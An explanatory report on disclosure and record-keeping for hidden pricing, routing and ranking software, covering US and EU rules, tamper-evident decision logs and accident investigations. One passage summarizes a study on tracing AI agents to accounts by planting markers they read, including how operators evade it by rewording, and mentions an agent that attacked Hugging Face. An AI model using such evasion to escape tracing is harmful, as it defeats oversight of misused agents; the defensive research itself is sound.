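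An adequate notice must include the fact that the price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it, and the types of data used. Telling customers that their price is "specially selected" would probably be misleading, since it leaves out nearly everything they would want to know. The FTC would accept a clear statement that the price depends on the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same retailer through the same login. New York's notice gives the first element and only hints at the other two.

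The FTC also lists seven practices that would raise concerns if a company did not disclose them properly. In one, a grocer charges more for milk because its data show several children in the home. In another, a ride-hailing company raises the fare for someone who has no rival app installed. In a third, a company charges more for a ride to a medical facility because the passenger appears to have a life-threatening emergency.

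This approach means a company can be held responsible for what it doesn't disclose. Under the deception test, the FTC would have to show only that the seller let people believe something untrue that mattered to their choice, not that $4.79 is a bad price for eggs. According to the statement, a business that sets prices with personal data may also break the law if it hasn't checked that people consented to that use.

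But the policy is a proposal, and even a final version would not bind the FTC or anyone else. The agency would have to prove a violation of an existing law in each case. Shortly before comments closed on September 18, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the FTC for a timeline to finalize the policy. In late October the agency was still collecting facts. It ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information on personalized pricing, according to an FTC (2026) press release.

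### A notice that leads to a source

US credit law has a much older model. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant or charges more because of a consumer report must tell the applicant so in an adverse-action notice. In the notice, the lender must name the agency that supplied the report and explain that the agency did not make the decision. The applicant is entitled to a free copy of the report and can dispute anything they think is wrong, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons.

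This notice divides the decision between two organizations and gives the applicant a reason to contact each one, which New York's can't do. If the report lists somebody else's debt, the agency has to deal with it. If the report is correct but the lender weighed it badly, the applicant can take that up with the lender. The FTC cites the credit law as support for its own proposal.

Credit law doesn't require a notice to the grocery shopper, because it generally covers reports used for credit, insurance, jobs and similar decisions. Its approach of notifying people and letting them inspect their data also works best when the harm comes from an error. Suppose a grocer's software correctly predicts that a shopper with four children will buy milk at almost any price. The shopper could inspect the data, find it accurate and still pay more.

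Such a notice would suit routing apps better, although none of these laws requires one there. When an app sends a driver toward a bridge that no longer exists, the cause is usually a wrong entry in someone's data. If the app showed the source of its information on that road and when someone last checked it, a driver or county engineer would know whom to contact. The notice would also help an investigator decide later whether to start with the map company or the road authority.

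### Europe's rules

The European Union regulates ranking more directly than the United States does. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires them to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The terms must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several rankings, the control must be easy to reach from where the ranked items appear. Small companies are mostly exempt, and the largest platforms must also offer a ranking that is not based on profiling.

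These rules let a regulator compare what a platform does with what it has published. They are less useful to a person harmed by a particular post, because the terms describe the system in general, not why it showed that person that post. Article 26 requires more for advertisements, where platforms must show, with each ad, who paid for it and the main reasons it reached this user.

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 50 sets disclosure rules for chatbots, artificially generated content, and systems that read emotions or sort people by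 biometric features.

Articles 26(11) and 86 apply only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not of groceries or fares. The list also covers software that assigns work according to a worker's behavior or personal traits, so a courier might be entitled to ask why a delivery platform keeps offering them bad jobs. It includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them. The Act leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, whereas New York's law includes it.

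Under the Act's original timetable, all three articles were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties, including Article 26(11), to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. Anyone relying on that article should check which date applies.

An older EU consumer law rule, in effect since 2022, requires online sellers to tell customers before a purchase if they personalized the price through automated decision-making. Like New York's notice, this disclosure covers the use of an automated system but not the data it used or the basis for its decision.

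| | What someone can do with it | Pricing | Routing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York notice | Prove that an algorithm used personal data, or report a seller who hid it | If the price uses personal data | No | No |
| FTC proposal | Hold the seller to account for its silence | If the price uses personal data and buyers expect one price for all | No | No |
| US adverse-action notice | Get the report and dispute errors with a named agency | Mainly credit and insurance | No | No |
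| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Compare a platform's conduct with its published criteria | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | Ask the deployer for an explanation | Credit, life and health insurance | At most, how couriers get jobs | Rarely |
| EU consumer law | Learn that the price is personalized | If an automated system personalized it | No | No |

Few disclosure rules cover routing. Google Maps is on the EU's list of very large platforms, but Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers how a platform suggests or prioritizes information, and a calculated route doesn't clearly fit that description.

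### The price test with no personal data

The pricing column also has a gap, which seems to include the Instacart tests. New York's law covers only algorithms that use personal data, so if Instacart did assign shoppers at random, the state's notice would probably not have appeared beside the $4.79 eggs.

One could argue that randomly assigned prices still use personal data. To show a shopper the same prices from one screen to the next, the software presumably has to remember which group the shopper's account or device belongs to, and that information is linked to a consumer. The retailers say New York's definition of personal data is broad enough to cover an item in an online shopping cart. But a court could easily decide that an account number is not used to set the price if it only keeps the shopper in a randomly chosen group.

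California's Assembly Bill 2564, introduced in February 2026, would ban most prices based on personal information that retailers collect through electronic surveillance. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the exceptions include random variations in what different customers see on a website or app. New York's One Fair Price Act would add a notice for algorithms that change prices more than once a day without using personal data. That notice might not cover random price tests either, since a test can give five people five different prices and leave them unchanged for a week.

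The FTC's reasoning also applies to the egg shopper, because a randomly drawn price contradicts the belief that everyone sees the same price just as much as one based on a personal profile would. The general test for deception could therefore cover random prices, but the proposed policy and all seven of its examples concern only prices based on personal data.

A lawmaker might have good reasons to treat random price tests more leniently. Software that picks people at random can't single out the sick or the desperate, and someone who pays more this week may pay less next week. But companies run these tests to learn how much more they can charge, and a shopper in the expensive group loses the same 80 cents whether or not the choice was random. The simplest solution is to require a notice whenever customers at the same store see different prices at the same time, whatever the reason. Instacart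 worded its December 2025 promise in much the same way.

### Whether anyone reads them

All these rules rely on people reading notices, and most people do not. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part. This suggests that few people will read the explanation of a ranking system that Article 27 puts in the terms and conditions.

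Asking people to agree to terms does not ensure that they know what the terms say. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed their data to be shared with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 98% of the students missed both clauses.

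A short notice beside the price has a better chance, so EPIC's comparison with calorie counts is useful. A 2025 review by Cochrane, which pools medical and public health studies, found that calorie labels reduced the calories people chose by 1.8% on average, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The effect is real but small, even though most people already know what to do with a calorie count, whereas someone who learns that an algorithm used their data has to guess whether to worry.

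The closest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment on notices about personalized prices, run in Ireland and Chile by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD reported in 2021 that the notices had only limited effects on whether participants recognized and understood the practice, or on what they bought. Real shoppers might be more attentive because they are spending their own money, but they are also busier.

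People's reactions may also depend on what they learn about the data. The FTC cites a 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues in which people thought prices based on an individual's personal information were less fair than prices set for broader groups. According to a Pew survey that EPIC quotes, 67% of Americans understand little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Many people who read New York's notice will not know what "your personal data" might include.

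A notice can be useful even when few shoppers respond to it, because consumer groups, journalists and the attorney general's staff also read notices and know how to act on them. A notice aimed at shoppers may therefore work more like a public register in practice, so it should include the details these professionals need.

### When knowing doesn't help

Several advocacy groups think disclosure is not enough. EPIC defended New York's notice in court in February 2026, but in June it urged the governor to sign a bill that would replace the notice, in *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). Schwartz (2026) supports California's bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans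 From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the FTC should restrict harmful uses of personal data and let people control how companies use their data to set prices. Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* that Consumer Reports was encouraged by the FTC's proposal but worried that it would leave shoppers reading detailed disclosures.

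Their case is most convincing for the FTC's own example of the ride to a medical facility. If the app properly disclosed everything, including that the fare was higher because the passenger seemed to be in danger of dying, the passenger would understand and still pay. A notice protects people by letting them walk away, so it does little for someone who can't. In a footnote, the FTC declines to take a position on whether personalized pricing can be unfair even when a company has fully disclosed it.

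Retailers say this misrepresents how they use data. The Retail Industry Leaders Association, whose members include Best Buy and Home Depot, told senators that retailers do not use personal data to raise prices, because they would lose customers' loyalty. The research summarized by the FTC is mixed. Personalized pricing is likely to raise profits, but it helps some customers and hurts others, and customers become less likely to benefit as it gets more sophisticated. Competition protects shoppers reasonably well in a town with four supermarkets, but it does little for someone already in an ambulance or a hired car. A notice is probably enough for most groceries, but prices that exploit an emergency need a separate rule.

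### Rewriting a notice

Suppose a grocer called Hillside Market uses past orders to raise some customers' prices. New York's notice would tell these customers that an algorithm used their data. The following version is longer, but a phone can show the first two lines beside the price and the rest after a tap.

> Your price is $4.79. Our standard price today is $3.99. Hillside Market raised your price because your past orders suggest you would pay more. We used your orders at this store under this login since January. You can see or correct this data, or ask for the standard price. Your price reference is 7F-2093.

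The first line addresses the retailers' objection by making clear whether the customer is getting a surcharge or a discount. A store that took 50 cents off for a loyalty member would be glad to show it. The second line names a company, so customers know whom to ask. The FTC's proposal would call for the basis and the data, and the right to a correction comes from credit law. Many people will never tap for more, so the most important lines have to come first.

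In a random price test, the second and third lines would change. The store could write: "Customers here are paying between $3.99 and $4.79 today. We chose your price at random, without using information about you." An outside investigator would learn the whole range from one screenshot, without recruiting any testers.

The reference number is for use when a customer complains or a regulator calls. It helps only if Hillside Market or its software supplier has stored the price that 7F-2093 refers to, the software version that set it and the data that went in.

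## Keeping records that trace an outcome to its source

A reference number like 7F-2093 points to a decision record, a stored entry that lets someone later work out which component, version, settings and inputs produced a particular outcome. Most software already writes logs, but engineers mainly use them to find faults. An ordinary log may contain nothing about a $4.79 price that the software charged as intended, because that is not a fault.

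### What a record should contain

| Field | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Time | Which other outcomes to compare this one with |
| Component and version | Which software acted, and whether an update has changed it since |
| Settings | What limits and goals people had given it |
| Experiment group | Whether a test was running, and which version of the test this person got |
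| Inputs, or a fingerprint of them | Whether the data was wrong, out of date or personal |
| Output | What the person was shown or told to do |
| Default it replaced | How much difference the component made |
| Responsible owner | Who can explain the settings and change them |
| Supplier | Which other company may hold part of the explanation |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can rebuild the file from the code. Common fingerprints take up 32 bytes however large the file is. Hillside can therefore put a fingerprint of a shopper's order history in the record and keep the history somewhere else. If Hillside later produces an order history, an investigator can check whether it is the one the software used.

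A record of the default price would have settled much of the argument about Instacart's price tests, because it would have shown which of the five egg prices was standard. The default should come from the store's own dated price list, because a company that let its pricing software supply it could make every price look like a discount.

Many companies would struggle to fill in the record's "responsible owner" field. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report that software accounts and credentials outnumber those of human staff by more than 80 to 1, and they argue that most organizations don't know who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. The field should name the job of whoever can change the system's settings. If it names a clerk or courier instead, the record will make it easier to blame them for someone else's choice.

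### A price and a route

The following two records are invented. The first is for Hillside's eggs, and the second is for a courier whose delivery app suggested crossing a bridge that no longer exists.

| Field | Eggs (7F-2093) | Courier's route |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 17:42 | 14 October 2026, 21:08 |
| Component and version | Price model 4.2, machine-learned | Route finder 11.0, fixed rules |
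| Settings | Move the standard price by up to 80 cents | Fastest route by car; ignore the age of map entries |
| Experiment group | None | None |
| Inputs | Fingerprint of this login's orders since January | Start, destination, traffic at 21:08, map edition of 2 October; Mill Bridge "open," last checked March 2019 |
| Output | $4.79 | Over Mill Bridge, 11 minutes |
| Default it replaced | $3.99, from that day's price list | Next-best route, by the county road, 16 minutes |
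| Responsible owner | Head of pricing, Hillside Market | Head of logistics, delivery company |
| Supplier | Maker of the price model | Map company |

The model raised the price of the eggs by the full 80 cents allowed, so the obvious person to question is the head of pricing, who set that limit. The route finder worked as its makers intended, but it used a map entry that was seven years old. An investigator would want to know where the entry came from and why the delivery company set the software to ignore the age of its information. If the record left out the date of the last check, the bridge would look like a reasonable choice.

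Routes have no equivalent of a standard price, so the next-best route has to serve as the default for comparison. It is a rough substitute, because a courier without the app might have taken a third route.

### What the records cost

Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, according to Groundwork Collaborative. If each order has 20 items, about the size of the baskets in the tests, and each item needs a 200-byte record, the total is:

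300,000,000 × 20 × 200 bytes = 1.2 trillion bytes, or 1.2 terabytes a year.

That fits on one cheap hard drive. Two hundred bytes per record is enough if the record uses short codes for the version, the settings and the owner, and a separate list gives their full names. Shoppers also see prices for things they don't buy. If they see 50 prices for every item they order, the total rises to 60 terabytes, which still fits on a few large drives.

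Records of ranking take more storage. A social network that shows 100 million people 200 posts a day would create 20 billion records daily, or about 1.5 million gigabytes a year if each record were the same size, and these would cover only the posts people saw. A seller whose products the software ranked too low to be seen would need records of the items it passed over, and there may be hundreds of those for each item on the screen. A platform, unlike a grocer, could reasonably say that it can't keep everything and save complete records for a random sample of screens instead.

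For a pricing company, the main expense is the engineers' time. They have to add record-keeping to every part of the service that changes a price, keep old versions working and protect the data from theft.

### Running the decision again

A good record lets an engineer replay a decision by loading the stored version of the component, giving it the stored inputs and settings, and checking whether it produces the same output. If price model 4.2 again returns $4.79 for the eggs, the record is probably complete. A different price, such as $4.19, means that something is missing or someone has altered the record. Replay works best with fixed rules and machine-learned models that stay unchanged after release.

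A model that retrains every night on the day's sales is harder to replay, because the model that set a price in October may not exist in November. The company has to save a copy each time the model changes and number each copy separately, since a label such as "4.2" can cover a hundred different models. An engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, *record keeping*, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and each training run, which would let engineers rebuild a model they had not saved.

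Some newer systems also change in ways that retraining logs don't capture. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. These agents may update their model, memory, tools and working procedures as they run. Rerunning the right model with today's memory would therefore not recreate the conditions of the original decision. A memory entry that was harmless when written weeks earlier may also have shaped that decision, so a useful record would include when each entry was added and where it came from.

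Chance can also make an outcome hard to reproduce. A price test that assigns shoppers at random may put the same person in a different group on the second run, unless the company saved the original assignment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the same random numbers, different hardware can produce different text. The engineer can run such a system a thousand times to see how typical an answer was, but only the original record is evidence of what the system did at the time.

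Live data often disappears because nobody thinks of saving it. Route finders use current traffic, and ride-hailing fares depend on how many drivers are nearby. Consumer Reports lacked such data when it tested Lyft's fares. A company can save the traffic map once a minute and have each record refer to the right copy, instead of storing the whole map in every record.

The deployer has least control when the model runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier may change the model without changing its name, and the deployer can't save a copy of the old version. Only the contract can protect against this, by fixing the version, requiring notice of changes and obliging the supplier to keep old versions available long enough to investigate a complaint. Without such terms, the deployer can prove what it sent and what came back, but not why the model produced that output.

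### Records that nobody can quietly edit

The company with the records is often the company under investigation, so outsiders need a way to tell whether it has changed them. The usual method is to link the records with fingerprints. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the records and *H* is the program that computes a fingerprint, then

*h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁), and after that *h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on its record and on the previous fingerprint. If Hillside changed $4.79 to $3.99 in an old record, every later fingerprint would change too. Hillside could quickly recompute them all, however, so it must also send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, perhaps once a day. The 32 bytes it sends would reveal nothing about any shopper, and an altered history would no longer match them.

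A variation makes individual records easy to check. The company fingerprints its records in pairs, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint is left. With 6 billion records, this takes 33 rounds. To prove that one record is in the set, the company supplies 33 fingerprints, about a kilobyte in all, without revealing any other shopper's purchases.

These methods can't detect a record that was false from the start. A company could show a customer $4.79 and record $3.99, and the chain of records would still look intact. They also can't detect a price that was never recorded, though consecutive reference numbers on customers' receipts would make gaps easier to find. Someone has to compare the records with outside evidence, such as volunteers' screenshots. Uber could check Consumer Reports' ride data against its own records, but Consumer Reports couldn't check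 those records.

It makes sense for the company that runs the component to keep the full records, because it needs them for replay and a government database of everyone's groceries would create a new danger. A regulator or an independent body should hold the fingerprints. Record-keeping gets harder when two companies share the work. If the grocer sets the base price and the supplier's software runs the experiment, as Instacart described its own tests, neither company could explain what a shopper paid from its own records alone. Both would need to store the same reference number, and the grocer would need a contractual right to see the supplier's records.

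Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues gathered 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the risks of AI agents. Their paper, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), notes that the person who is supposed to oversee a system may see only its final output while another company holds the logs, and it describes this difficulty as common. A court can sometimes order a company to hand over its records, but only if someone kept them.

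### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act includes duties to keep logs, though none applies yet. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers, the Act's word for suppliers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under *Article 26*(6). Data protection law overrides both duties where they conflict.

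The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Companies decide what to log for all other systems, so a bank could probably comply with a log that left out the default or the responsible owner.

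In July 2026 the EU adopted the Commission's proposed delay. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the logging duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs its scoring software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone might therefore never have to keep these logs.

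Companies also don't have much technical guidance. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

The duties won't apply to most everyday systems, because Annex III leaves out groceries, fares and the ordinary ranking of posts. Its entry on safety components for road traffic probably doesn't cover routing either, because the July regulation narrowed that term to exclude systems that only assist users, improve efficiency or add convenience. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats AI that adjusts traffic lights or recognizes heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, but not software that only analyzes traffic to improve its flow. By that reasoning, a sensor that helps keep lorries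 off a weak bridge would need logs, but a navigation app probably wouldn't, even if it directed drivers to a missing bridge.

The regulation also puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems inside the largest online platforms, but this doesn't make a ranking system high-risk. The Commission's AI Office can order a company it supervises to keep data and documents needed to check compliance with the Act, but the order can't recover data the company has already deleted.

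Even where the duties apply, six months is a short time to keep records of a hidden component. A company that kept records for only the six-month minimum could have deleted its record of a January price before the Instacart volunteers started their tests in September.

### Tracing an AI agent to an account

These records are useful only to someone who knows which company to ask, and an outsider may be unable to tell which company is behind an AI agent. A badly configured price-monitoring agent might send a grocer's website millions of requests an hour, and the grocer would see the traffic but not know whose agent it was. After an agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face investigated the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd behavior in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that the agent was OpenAI's only when the two investigations connected.

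*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this connection deliberately. Most capable agents use a model that runs on a vendor's computers, so the vendor has a log of what the agent read, linked to a customer account. The grocer can see the agent's actions but not the account behind them, and the vendor can't see the actions. The protocol links the actions to the account by planting something recognizable where the agent will read it.

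1. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, chooses a marker and puts it in a web page or message that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent reads the marker, then sends the marker and a short time window to the vendors that might be running the model.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions in that window and ranks the ones that match.
4. The vendor can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the result to the authorized body for investigation.

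If the operator isn't trying to hide, the marker can be an odd reference code. The researchers recovered every code that reached the model, though codes in visible text and file names reached it more often than codes in hidden parts of a page. A hostile operator can remove such codes by rewording everything before the model sees it. To counter this, the researchers plant a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and topic or a page's purpose and layout. The vendor reports a match if it finds enough of them. The main tests used five features and required three for a match in conversations and four in web pages and hacking exercises.

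| | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knew every feature that might be in use and rewrote each one it found. This nearly defeated the protocol for conversations. Using nine features raised detection after the same attack to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a scammer would probably want to keep. An operator could instead discard every suspicious session, but at a stricter setting it would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations too.

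False matches are the more serious problem. If 10,000 unmarked conversations are running in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 innocent matches for one guilty account. A stricter setting that requires six of nine features reduces this to about 20 but finds only 79% of marked conversations. The protocol can shorten a list of suspects, but a match on its own is poor grounds for suspending anyone. The researchers call for a review before any action, and for authenticated requests that leave an audit trail.

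The tests were also easier than real life in some ways. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking came from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The protocol can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, and it depends on an honest vendor that keeps logs.

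It also works only if the agent comes back, so it is less useful for a single past harm. But Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough passage the agent has read can serve as a marker if it is unique in the time window. Someone who received one scam call or message might then be able to trace it from their own reply, if the agent passed the text on unchanged and the vendor still has the log.

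### When the records become surveillance

Logging users' identities and saving their sessions makes a system accountable, but it also creates a way to watch people. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox. Their example is a medical agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic. It must leave an audit trail, but the trail may contain a patient's most intimate information, and other people who get access to it may use it for purposes the patient never agreed to. Everyday records can also expose people. Six billion grocery records show who buys pregnancy tests and who has started buying much more wine, and a routing company that keeps a record of every trip knows who visits a clinic or a union office.

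The objection is strong but applies to only part of the record. The software version, the 80-cent limit and the date on the map entry contain no customer data, so a company can keep them for years. It can delete the personal part, such as the order history or the start and end of a trip, much sooner. If the linked records contain only fingerprints of the personal data, deleting the data doesn't break the chain.

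Someone can recover a phone number from its fingerprint. US phone numbers have ten digits, so there are at most 10 billion of them, and a fast computer can fingerprint them all in minutes and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the company should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint and destroy the value when it deletes the data.

If records are deleted quickly, they may be gone before anyone knows there is something to complain about. Giving customers their own copy would reduce this problem. Hillside could attach a digitally signed record to the order confirmation, so the shopper would still have proof after the store deleted its version. This would help people who keep old emails, but not a pedestrian hit by a car that an app had sent down the wrong street.

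Another reply is to keep the detailed records but seal them. Hillside could give an investigator the record for 7F-2093 and egg prices from the same hour, with names removed, and log every time someone opened the file. Similarly, under the agent protocol, the vendor searches its own logs and the authorized body never sees unrelated sessions. But journalists and consumer groups, who found the Instacart tests, would usually have no right to unseal the records.

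Companies could publish summaries. A store could report how many customers saw each price for each product each day, which would have taken four lines for Wheat Thins at the Seattle Safeway. A routing company could report how many trips it had sent over Mill Bridge since anyone last checked it, which would be useful to a county engineer. Small shops would have to group their figures, because a price that only one person saw may identify that person. A summary also can't prove what a particular shopper paid.

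Summaries also can't show whether the software treated some group worse unless the company has recorded who belongs to that group. Privacy law gives information about ethnicity or health its strongest protection. The July 2026 regulation makes an exception that lets suppliers and deployers of AI systems process such data, under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

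Jenkins and colleagues list several of these ideas as directions for research, including layered records, restricted access and different retention rules for routine data and evidence. They suggest judging a design by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected people can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. By that test, a fixed deletion date is a poor rule on its own, because a company could wait for it to pass. A complaint should stop the deletion of more than the complainant's own record. For example, a complaint about 7F-2093 should preserve every egg price Hillside showed that afternoon, because the shopper can't prove a surcharge without knowing what other people paid.

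## Investigating an incident when those affected did not know of the component

A stored record helps only if somebody has the job of reading it and the power to ask for more. In US transport, that job belongs to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency dating from 1967 that investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Its investigators work backwards from the wreckage, so they don't need a victim who knows what to complain about. This makes their methods useful for investigating hidden components, although some harms, such as a shopper's 80-cent loss, leave no physical wreckage to examine.

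### How the Board investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides whether to investigate, gathers facts, analyzes them, publishes a report and then presses for changes. These stages overlap and usually take 12 to 24 months in all, as the NTSB explains in *The Investigative Process*.

Evidence disappears quickly, so a team may travel to the site at once. Investigators collect recorders, maintenance records and interviews. The NTSB's staff can't know every machine, so it invites companies and agencies with technical knowledge to join the investigation as "parties." The manufacturer of a crashed plane might send engineers, but according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it can't send anyone in a legal or litigation job. The people a party sends report to the NTSB and check the factual reports for accuracy. They take no part in the analysis, though a party may propose its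 own findings. These proposals and the factual reports go into a public file called the docket.

The Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the "probable cause" and on any safety recommendations (NTSB, 2024). The recommendations can go to anyone who could prevent a repeat, such as a manufacturer, a regulator or a city. Recipients don't have to follow them, so the Board's staff follow up and keep urging them to act.

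### Why the Board does not assign blame

The NTSB leaves fault to courts and prosecutors. Fault requires a person who did something wrong, but a safety investigator also looks for conditions that made an accident more likely even if no one misbehaved. People may talk more openly to an investigator who isn't building a case against them, and companies have less reason to keep their engineers away.

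Federal law protects this separation. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a Board accident report in a civil suit for damages. The federal regulation in the eCFR applies this bar to the report that contains the Board's own determinations, including the probable cause. Litigants can use investigators' factual reports, which are separate. In a case over a helicopter part, a federal court in Washington State struck out the Board's report and the portions of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

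People seeking redress can use the Board's measurements and logs, but they have to pay their own experts to reach a conclusion that the Board has already published. Meanwhile, the company's engineers have taken part in the investigation from the start. Many US states give injured people only two years to sue, and a Board investigation can take about that long, so a family may have to file a lawsuit before it knows what happened.

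The most valuable discovery about a hidden component is usually that it existed and what it did that day. The bar covers the Board's conclusions but leaves those facts available to everyone. The delay probably hurts injured people more than losing the conclusions does.

### The blackout of 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread to eight US states and part of Canada. The relevant component was alarm software that followed fixed rules, not AI. Control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on it to tell them when a power line failed or carried too much current.

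*August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute. Just after 14:14, the alarm program got stuck processing a single event, and new data piled up until the storage space overflowed. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well.

At 14:41 the main server failed. The stuck program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure triggered an automatic page to the company's IT staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every process was running and believed they had solved the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and the IT staff had not told the control room about the server failures.

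Meanwhile, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines hit trees that had grown too tall. None was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44% of its limit. A neighboring utility had phoned at 14:32 about an earlier, brief fault on the third line. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the call because his own system showed no fault. Other callers also offered clues, but no control room operator told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working until 15:42.

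The operators therefore did not know of the failure. For an hour and a half, neither did the technicians, who knew that servers were crashing but not that the alarms had stopped. Investigators worked this out from transcripts of phone calls, the automatic pages, computer logs and data from equipment on the lines. They also found that some paper charts in the control room had drawn flat lines while the servers were down, but saw no sign that anyone had noticed.

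The records also let the task force check FirstEnergy's account. The company indicated that it had discovered the first line failure after a phone call at 15:36, but the investigators found nothing in the control room's logs or transcripts to show that it knew of the failure before the blackout was over. They also checked the physical evidence. Before accepting that burn marks on a tree came from that afternoon, they looked for earlier lasting failures caused by trees on the same lines since 2001 and found none on record.

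*Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004) describes a bug somewhere in software built from four million lines of code. The investigators did not consider the bug a sufficient explanation. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's own reliability body, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". People had chosen to run an alarm system that could fail silently and had let trees grow near power lines.

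The task force made 46 recommendations. The first was to replace the industry's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Congress provided for such rules in 2005.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both planes had a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, that sensor was out of calibration, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

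The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned it, The Phnom Penh Post reported. The crew on the plane's previous flight had struggled with the same fault and landed safely, but they did not fully record the warnings they received or the emergency procedure they used. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the investigators listed these missing entries as a contributing factor because neither the mechanics nor the next crew had the information.

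The plane's flight data recorder still held data from earlier flights, so the investigators could compare them with the last one. The recorder could show what MCAS had done, but not why the pilots had never heard of it. Much of that explanation came from documents. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records, held some two dozen official interviews and received information from whistleblowers, according to its report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee staff found that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

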